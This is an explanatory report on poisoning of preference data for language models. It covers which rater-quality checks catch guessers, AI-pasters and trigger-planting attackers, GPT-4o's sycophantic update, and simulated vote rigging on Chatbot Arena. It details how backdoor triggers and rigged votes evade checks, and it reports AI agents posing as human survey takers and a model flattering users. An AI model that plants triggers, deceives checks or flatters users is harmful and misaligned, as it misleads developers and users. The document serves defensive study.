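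Researchers looked for inconsistent ratings in two public datasets, PRISM and PluriHarms. One PRISM rater scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on different occasions. A PluriHarms rater scored one request for help defeating a reactor's safety systems at 100 for harm, and an equivalent request in different words at 0.

When a rater judged two very similar items, the scores differed by at least 15 points in 20% of cases in PRISM and 36% in PluriHarms. The paper also reports a median inconsistency rate of 56% per PRISM rater, which is hard to reconcile with the overall 20% unless many raters judged only a few such pairs.

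Ghafouri and colleagues report that people who passed attention checks still gave inconsistent answers, and that personal characteristics didn't predict the inconsistency. A changed answer is therefore weak evidence of carelessness and even weaker evidence of malice.

Removing the most inconsistent raters from PluriHarms reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Consistent raters scored prompts about 13 points higher for harm. Some of this may come from the scale, because a person who scores nearly everything close to 100 can't be very inconsistent. Whether such filtering produces a better reward model is still unknown.

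A malicious rater with a fixed aim can pass all of these tests by making the same wrong choice every time. The tests work better against someone who always clicks the first answer, because swapping the two answers reverses that person's apparent preference.

### Attention checks and AI answers

Attention checks can be unreliable even with human respondents. *A General Statistical Framework for Attention and Manipulation Checks* (2026) reanalyzes a survey experiment that used four attention checks. Passing one check correlated only modestly with passing another, so people who pass a check aren't necessarily attentive throughout the survey.

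Software can also pass quality checks. *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025) describes an automated survey taker built from OpenAI's o4-mini and given an invented age, education and income. It passed 99.8% of attention checks in 6,000 trials. When a question told humans to type 17 and language models to type the first digits of pi, the program typed 17 every time. It also imitated human reading times, mouse movements and typing errors.

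Much smaller models can also pass attention checks on an easier test. In *The Race between Agentic AI Capabilities and Data Quality Control*, Panda, Chona and colleagues (2026) ran three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on a survey site they had built. The models passed every embedded attention check in 600 runs. The page's code labeled the questions and options in a form that software could read, which helped the models.

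Survey companies reply that they use stronger checks. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026), Prolific's authenticity checker identified all 125 surveys that AI systems had completed and wrongly flagged none of 124 human ones. The study's lead author works for Prolific, and with samples of this size the true error rates could be as high as about 2.4%. In a published reply to Westwood, ResearchDMR points out that his program never had to build up a credible account history or get past device checks.

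Panda and colleagues distinguish full automation from cases where a person asks a chatbot and enters its answers by hand. Device checks may not help in the second case, because a real person is using a real device. This kind of AI use may be common. Westwood cites a 2024 Prolific sample in which 34.3% of people admitted using AI for open-ended survey questions. Choosing between two answers is a different task, so this figure doesn't directly apply to preference raters.

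In preference work, a rater who copies an AI's choices might look better than an honest one. In *HumanAgencyBench*, OpenAI's o3 agreed with the average human score more closely than individual crowdworkers did. Agreement checks and gold questions with clear answers would then favor raters who copy, and the developer would pay for human judgments but train on another model's preferences.

### Timing and other traces of behavior

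Checco and colleagues suggest using timing to judge apparent effort, by looking for workers who are very fast or who spend much less time on ordinary items than on gold questions. They warn that this could penalize honest people who work quickly or who take extra care when they recognize a check. Colluding workers could also hide their speed by doing several tasks in parallel.

Research Live's *The right safeguards can protect public opinion polls from AI pollution*, an industry commentary, claims that device, network and interaction signals are close to 100% effective at distinguishing automated from human activity. Even if that is right, a malicious rater who reads every answer carefully before choosing the wrong one would look like a diligent human.

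### Entry tests, reputation and expert review

An entry test measures what raters can do when they know they are being tested. A reputation score shows whether earlier customers accepted their work. Rizoiu and colleagues required workers to have at least 1,000 completed tasks and a 98% approval rate, but still got some who labeled without reading. They attribute this to customers' reluctance to reject bad work.

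A rater's good record may have been earned by someone else. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* describes Facebook posts in which people bought and sold Mechanical Turk worker accounts. It also describes networks where people share advice on getting into paid surveys.

Expert review tests whether a label matches an expert's judgment. It is the most flexible check because an expert can notice an odd prompt as well as a wrong label, but it is too slow to apply to everything. Reviewing a sample can still be effective if an attacker's bad labels are concentrated.

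Suppose one rater supplied 4% of Anthropic's harmlessness data, about 1,700 pairs, and poisoned 212 of them with a trigger. A random sample of 20 of the rater's pairs would have a 93% chance of including at least one poisoned pair. On average, the sample would contain two or three poisoned pairs and, at the error rate estimated earlier, about three honest mistakes. The expert checking the sample would still have to recognize the trigger.

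### Checking users who choose their own questions

Cai and Li propose a check for ordinary chatbot users. The company generates the two answers with different models, one known to be better, and counts how often each user prefers the better model's answer. This requires no entry tests or gold questions.

A user who clicks at random will choose the better of two models 50% of the time, while an attentive user might choose it 70% of the time. An algorithm estimates where each user falls in this range, and the company keeps only the attentive users' votes for training. Cai and Li report that this filtering improved the trained models in their experiments.

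By the same approximation as before, it takes about 50 votes to distinguish a user who chooses the better model 70% of the time from one who chooses it 50% of the time. If the two models are closer in quality and attentive users choose the better one only 60% of the time, it takes about 200 votes, which many users may never cast.

The method also needs a good estimate of how often attentive users prefer the better model. Cai and Li suggest that experts could estimate this from a few tens of examples, but an estimate from 40 examples has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points. If the company assumes 70% and the truth is 60%, a fully attentive user will look only half attentive.

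A user who sincerely prefers the weaker model's style, perhaps because its answers are shorter, would look careless. A user who deliberately chose the worse answer every time would also look careless, because the attentiveness score can't go below zero. The filter would drop both users' votes without showing why they voted that way.

### What would count as evidence of intent

A developer can arrange the labeling work so that wrong labels are harder to explain innocently. The following arguments are inferred from how the attacks work, not from experiments on raters.

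**Errors that cluster on one subject** are informative if they all point the same way. Someone guessing on 20 pairs about a medicine would get all 20 wrong about once in a million times. A rater who does so is probably not guessing, but may have misunderstood something or sincerely hold a minority opinion. The developer can ask the rater for reasons, and can ask factual questions about the medicine that leave little room for opinion.

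**Random reassignment** helps show whether errors come from difficult items or a dishonest rater. The developer gives the disputed pairs to other people and gives the suspected rater new pairs on the same subject. If the others make the same mistakes, the items are probably confusing. If only the suspected rater keeps making mistakes, the items aren't the cause.

**Separating prompt writers from rankers** can make a trigger harder to plant and also provide evidence of deliberate poisoning. Suppose a developer has other people rank the answers to most of a writer's prompts but lets the writer rank a few. If the writer prefers harmful answers only on their own prompts that contain a particular phrase, carelessness is a poor explanation.

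Two accounts with the same device or payment details may belong to one person evading a limit on each rater's share of the data. But employees of a labeling firm may share an office network, and family members may share a computer. The evidence that one person controls both accounts is much stronger if they also make the same unusual errors on the same narrow subject.

### Which checks catch which raters

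In the table, "catches" means the check is likely to flag the rater, "misses" means it does not flag the rater, and "misidentifies" means it flags an honest rater as a bad one. "Misses" is therefore the right result for an honest dissenter. Cells marked "tested" have direct evidence from an experiment or a real labeling project, and all other cells are inferred.

| Rater | Gold questions | Agreement checks | Attention checks | Timing and behavior | Repeated items | Entry tests and reputation | Expert review |
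|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guesser | Catches: about half wrong | Catches: agreement near chance | Catches: skips instructions | Catches: often too fast | Catches: contradicts own answers | Misses: careless workers had high approval (tested by Rizoiu and colleagues) | Catches: many clear errors |
| Pattern-clicker | Catches: the right answers vary | Catches, unless the pattern matches the commonest label | Catches: ignores instructions | Catches: fast and regular | Catches: fails when answers swap places | Misses: same evidence as for the guesser (tested) | Catches: many clear errors |
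| AI-paster | Misses: AI gets clear cases right | Misses: AI tracks average opinion | Misses: automated survey takers passed (tested by Westwood and Panda and colleagues) | Catches full automation (tested by Prolific), but may miss a person copying answers | Misses: AI is fairly consistent | Misses: AI can take the test | Misses: labels look sensible |
| Honest dissenter | Misses: clear cases aren't in dispute | Misidentifies: looks unreliable | Misses: reads carefully | Misses: works normally | Misidentifies some: attentive raters also change their answers (tested by Ghafouri and colleagues) | Misidentifies if the test rewards majority opinion | Misidentifies if the expert shares the majority's view |
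| Constant flipper | Catches: nearly all wrong | Catches: very low reliability score (tested in simulation by Miao and colleagues) | Misses: follows instructions | Misses: works normally | Misses: consistently wrong | Misses: can behave during the test | Catches: nearly all wrong |
| Trigger-only attacker | Misses: no gold question has the trigger | Misses, unless others rate the same triggered pairs | Misses: follows instructions | Misses: works normally | Misses: answers consistently | Misses: no trigger in the test | Catches if the sample includes triggered pairs and the expert notices |
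| Colluding group | Misses: members learn which items are gold (tested in simulation by Checco and colleagues) | Misses: members build up good scores (tested in simulation by Miao and colleagues) | Misses: members follow instructions | Misses, unless accounts share devices | Misses: members can agree on fixed answers | Misses: members can share answers or buy accounts | Catches if the sample includes their target items |

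## What has been observed in deployed systems and labeling companies

There is no publicly confirmed case of a rater deliberately poisoning a deployed language model with preference labels or votes. This is limited reassurance, because a case becomes public only if the developer notices the behavior, traces it to particular labels, works out that the rater chose them on purpose, and decides to tell people.

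Developers may not even notice, because a planted trigger can leave ordinary test scores unchanged, as it did in Rando and Tramèr's experiment.

Suppose an observer thinks there is a 20% chance that someone has poisoned a major chatbot this way. If 90% of such attacks became public, hearing of none would lower that estimate to about 2%. If only 10% became public, the estimate would fall only to about 18%. The absence of reports is stronger evidence against crude attacks, because users would soon notice them.

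The closest historical case is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in March 2016 and withdrew within a day because it was posting racist and abusive messages. Microsoft blamed a coordinated attack by some users, who influenced Tay by talking to it rather than by rating its answers. Some of the posts repeated what users had told Tay to say, and Microsoft didn't explain in its apology how much of the rest came from learning.

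### Users' votes and the GPT-4o update

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt late on April 27 and began restoring the previous version the next day.

In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It gave a fuller account on May 2 in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). OpenAI trains its models with several weighted reward signals for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. OpenAI believes the changes in the update together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

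OpenAI didn't give the real weights, but an example with invented numbers shows how a small change in them could do this. Suppose the primary signal scores a candid answer 1 point above a flattering one, while the signal from users' votes scores the flattering answer 3 points higher. With 80% of the weight on the primary signal and 20% on the votes, the candid answer leads by 0.2. With 70% and 30%, the flattering answer leads by 0.2. At $\beta = 0.1$, the exact solution described earlier would multiply the odds in favor of the leading answer by about 7 in each case.

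The update also changed how the model used fresher data and its memory of earlier conversations. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes may have combined to cause the problem, though each had looked beneficial alone. It said that user feedback can sometimes favor agreeable answers and had probably amplified the shift.

OpenAI's checks before release missed the problem for different reasons:

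- **Automated tests** of the model's behavior generally looked good, but none of the tests used to approve releases measured sycophancy.
- **Trials with a small number of users** suggested that people liked the new model.
- **Expert testers** didn't name sycophancy as a problem, though some felt that the model's behavior was slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because the other results were positive.

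The user trials had a weakness because OpenAI judges them partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes and by users' choices between two answers, the same kind of feedback it used to train the update. If users tend to reward flattery, a more flattering model will do better in both training and the trials. A group of malicious voters large enough to influence training could also influence the trials, if its members were among the users selected.

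OpenAI has since added sycophancy tests to its release process and committed to blocking releases over such problems even when user trials look good.

The incident is good evidence that votes can change the behavior of a widely used model. It doesn't show malice or carelessness by raters, since OpenAI didn't report any abuse and the people who upvoted agreeable answers presumably did like them. Because the change came from a taste that many users shared, the incident is weak evidence of what a small group could do. Only simulations such as *LLM Hypnosis* have addressed that question. OpenAI's fuller account leaves out how many votes it used, how many users cast them, and whether it screened them for abuse.

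### How many votes it takes to move a ranking

Public comparison sites allow better measurements because the best known, Chatbot Arena (later LMArena, now Arena), has published many of its votes. The site shows visitors two answers from anonymous models, asks which is better, and reveals the models' names after the vote. It ranks the models with the Bradley–Terry formula, which gives each model one score, whereas a reward model scores each answer separately.

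To rig a ranking, an attacker must first identify which model wrote each answer. Researchers at Google and four universities showed in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) that this is fairly easy. They collected 50 answers per prompt from each of 22 models and trained simple classifiers on word counts. With well-chosen prompts, the classifiers could distinguish most models' answers from those of the other models more than 95% of the time.

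The researchers then simulated an attacker on a copy of the site's records of about 1.7 million votes. The attacker voted for or against one model whenever the classifier recognized it, and otherwise didn't vote.

| Model and starting rank | Result | Votes | Prompts submitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o, 1st | Falls to 2nd | 557 | 35,000 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024), 3rd | Falls to 4th | 3,125 | 196,000 |
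| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 5th | Rises to 4th | 322 | 18,000 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 5th | Rises to 1st | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| Llama 13B, 129th | Rises to 125th | 381 | 24,000 |

There are far more prompts than votes because the site picks models more or less at random, so any one of about 130 models appears in only about 1.5% of pairs.

Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, found a way to raise a model's rank by also voting on pairs that don't include it. Suppose the attacker's model is just behind a rival, and the site shows the rival's answer next to one from a much weaker model. A vote for the weaker model lowers the rival's score, which may be enough for the attacker's model to overtake it. In idealized simulations with 20,000 rigged votes, about 1% of the total, this strategy raised models by about ten places on average, compared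 with four when the attacker voted only on pairs that included the attacker's model. The strategy still gained five or six places when that model never appeared.

Min and colleagues report that a few hundred votes can improve a model's rank, but their largest gains took many thousands. These results assumed an idealized attacker who knew which models were being compared. In a more realistic test with 25 models, where a classifier had to guess the models' identities, the average gain was three to five places.

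### Honest votes that favor one model

Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *Leaderboard Hacking*, tested a simpler rule on a public set of about 100,000 votes. The attacker votes for the target model when it appears and for the worse model when it doesn't. With at most 10,000 added votes, the rule moved models up by as many as 15 places. Gains of two or three places often took fewer than 2,000 votes, or 2% of the total.

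Fleisig and colleagues also describe an attack that needs no false votes. A model that is unusually good at Amharic will win more often if someone keeps asking questions in Amharic, even if that person always votes for the better answer. They simulated this by adding real votes from the language in which each target model ranked highest.

This kind of attack matters to any developer who trains on feedback from users who choose their own questions. Most quality checks look for wrong labels, but here every label could be right, because the distortion comes from which questions people ask. Asking mostly in one language isn't suspicious either, since many honest users do that.

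Rankings can also be fragile without an attacker. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025) looks for the votes whose removal would change the order. According to The Decoder's *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns*, removing two of 57,477 votes changed the top model on Chatbot Arena. In both votes, the leading version of GPT-4 had lost to a model ranked below 40th.

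As with flipped labels in reward-model training, surprising votes change the scores most. If a model is expected to win 95% of the time, a loss changes its score 19 times as much as a win, so one careless vote can have a noticeable effect when two models are nearly tied. But the two models that swapped places were both versions of GPT-4, so a user might not have noticed much difference between them. The ranking on MT-bench, a smaller comparison that uses 80 carefully written questions and expert raters, was much harder to change. Changing its top model required removing 92 of 3,355 judgments, or 2.7%.

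Careless voting on a larger scale can have a larger effect. *Text-to-Image Models Leave Identifiable Signatures* (2025), which examines rankings of image generators, cites an earlier experiment in which adversarial or low-quality votes were added to the data or substituted for existing votes. When they made up 10% of the data, they moved a model by up to five places.

### Defenses against rigged votes

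*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* estimates that attacking an undefended site would cost about \$440, nearly all of it for building the classifier. A site can raise that cost by requiring logins, limiting how much each account can do, or making users solve a puzzle for each vote. If each account could submit only 100 prompts, moving Claude 3.5 Sonnet from fifth to first would take 2,060 accounts.

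The site could also ignore repeated prompts. The attacker would then have to train a new classifier for each prompt, at about \$2.20 each, and the same attack would cost roughly \$450,000. Attackers who use every pair, as Min and colleagues do, would need fewer prompts, and an attacker who owns the target model could recognize its answers more cheaply.

Finding the attackers by their votes is harder. The same researchers tested a statistical check that flags users whose choices differ too much from those of typical users. It caught attackers who voted at random on pairs that didn't include their target, but failed when they voted for the model with the higher public ranking in those pairs. The researchers then simulated publishing a slightly false ranking, which helped catch attackers who copied it, but a less accurate ranking is less useful to honest readers.

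Min and colleagues got similar results with this kind of check. It detected one version of their attack, but when the attacker mixed in about 20% normal votes, detection fell to 20% and the attack lost less than 15% of its effect.

They also tried discarding votes that contradicted the models' past results. Even when the filter discarded every vote against a model with more than a 70% chance of winning, their attacks gained six or seven places, compared with about ten without it. The filter also discards honest votes. If raters prefer one model's answers 75% of the time, it would discard the other 25% of votes and make that model appear to win every time.

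The statistical check relies on the difference between a rater who favors one model's answers on every subject and one who guesses. A labeling company could look for the same pattern, but contractors seldom have a reason to favor a particular model, and an attacker who cares about one topic may not show the pattern.

### Whether anyone has rigged the votes

All these attacks were simulations of what malicious voters could do. In January 2025, Chatbot Arena's operators said they weren't aware of any real attempt to manipulate the ranking. An anonymous forum user later claimed to have rigged votes to win bets on the ranking. The operators pointed to their defenses, and no public evidence shows whether the attempt worked.

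Betting can give people a motive to rig Arena's ranking of AI models, even if they have no connection to an AI company. According to Castle's *Will prediction markets turn your platform into a bot target*, the betting site Polymarket has a market on which company will have the best AI model at the end of 2026. It pays out according to Arena's ranking at noon Eastern Time on December 31.

Castle, which sells bot-detection software, doesn't report any rigging of Arena. Its closest example is a song that briefly topped Spotify's US chart in June 2026. The betting site Kalshi paid out on that result. Spotify later removed more than 500,000 artificial streams and moved the song to fourth, too late to stop the payout. Nobody has publicly proved that the streams were connected to the bets.

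### Whether the votes also train models

Votes on comparison sites can end up in training data. LMArena says in its leaderboard policy that it shares conversation data with companies that test unreleased models on the site, to help them improve those models. By one estimate, Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the data collected there. The site has also published the roughly 100,000 votes that Fleisig and colleagues used, so anyone can train a reward model on them.

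The policy doesn't specify what the companies do with the data. They might train on the prompts alone, use the votes as preference labels, or only study where their models lose. An outsider therefore can't tell how much a rigged vote would affect any particular reward model.

Rigged votes would probably be a small share of a large dataset. The 3,127 votes that moved Claude 3.5 Sonnet from fifth to first are less than 0.2% of 1.7 million. But in a public release of 100,000 votes, 2,000 rigged votes would be 2%, which is within the range that has planted triggers in some experiments. These votes wouldn't plant a trigger, because the attacker picks answers by which model wrote them. A reward model trained on them would more likely learn to favor the style of the attacker's model, even when its answers are worse. Nobody has published a test of this.

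### Spam and open documents at Scale AI

Labeling companies have had problems that are easier to explain by financial motives or poor security than by sabotage. In June 2025, Inc. magazine reported, citing internal documents, that Scale AI had struggled to keep spam out of a project for Google in 2023 and 2024. Some contributors allegedly lacked the required expertise and submitted worthless work for pay. Scale AI disputed the story and said its safeguards removed spam before it reached customers.

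If the allegations are true, these contributors were careless or dishonest about their work, but there is no sign that they wanted to change Google's models. It isn't publicly known how much of the spam, if any, Google used for training.

Business Insider reported in the same month that Scale AI had kept project documents for clients including Google, Meta and xAI in online files that anyone with the link could read and, in some cases, edit. Scale AI said it was investigating and had stopped users from sharing such files publicly. The company, rather than its raters, had been careless with security, and there is no public evidence that an outsider changed anything.

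Editable instructions could be a more serious weakness than a few false labels. A malicious rater can corrupt only their own work, but someone who secretly changed the guidelines could make hundreds of honest raters choose the wrong answer. The raters would agree with each other, so an agreement check wouldn't reveal the change. A check against gold questions might, unless the quality team had updated their answers to match the altered guidelines.

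Rented accounts and AI-written work are harder to assess. Much of the published evidence comes from survey takers and general crowdworkers, and it doesn't show how often either practice occurs in preference labeling. These workers have an obvious reason to save time or get around eligibility rules. Someone who buys an account could also be a saboteur, but a false identity alone isn't evidence of sabotage.

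### What developers disclose about raters

Developers say more about how they recruit raters than about how they would catch malicious ones. OpenAI's screening test for InstructGPT and Anthropic's use of Mechanical Turk qualifications both checked the quality of people's work. In its Claude 4 system card, Anthropic says the platforms that supply its workers must offer fair pay and safe working conditions, but the passage doesn't describe any screening for sabotage.

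There is even less public evidence about ordinary users. In its fuller explanation of the GPT-4o update, OpenAI says that users' votes became a reward signal, but doesn't mention limits on how much one account can contribute or any search for groups of accounts that vote together. It may well have such protections, but companies have good reason to keep the details of their fraud detection private, since attackers could use them.

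Chatbot Arena's operators have been more open. They published votes that outsiders could use to simulate attacks, and they worked with researchers to improve the site's defenses. They have said these defenses include bot detection, rate limits and checks for malicious users. As of January 2025, they also planned to add logins and more human-verification tests.

A developer could disclose useful information, such as how many votes it discards as fake, without explaining its detection rules. Castle notes that Reddit gave such a figure in July 2026, when it said its systems were revoking nearly two million fake votes a day.
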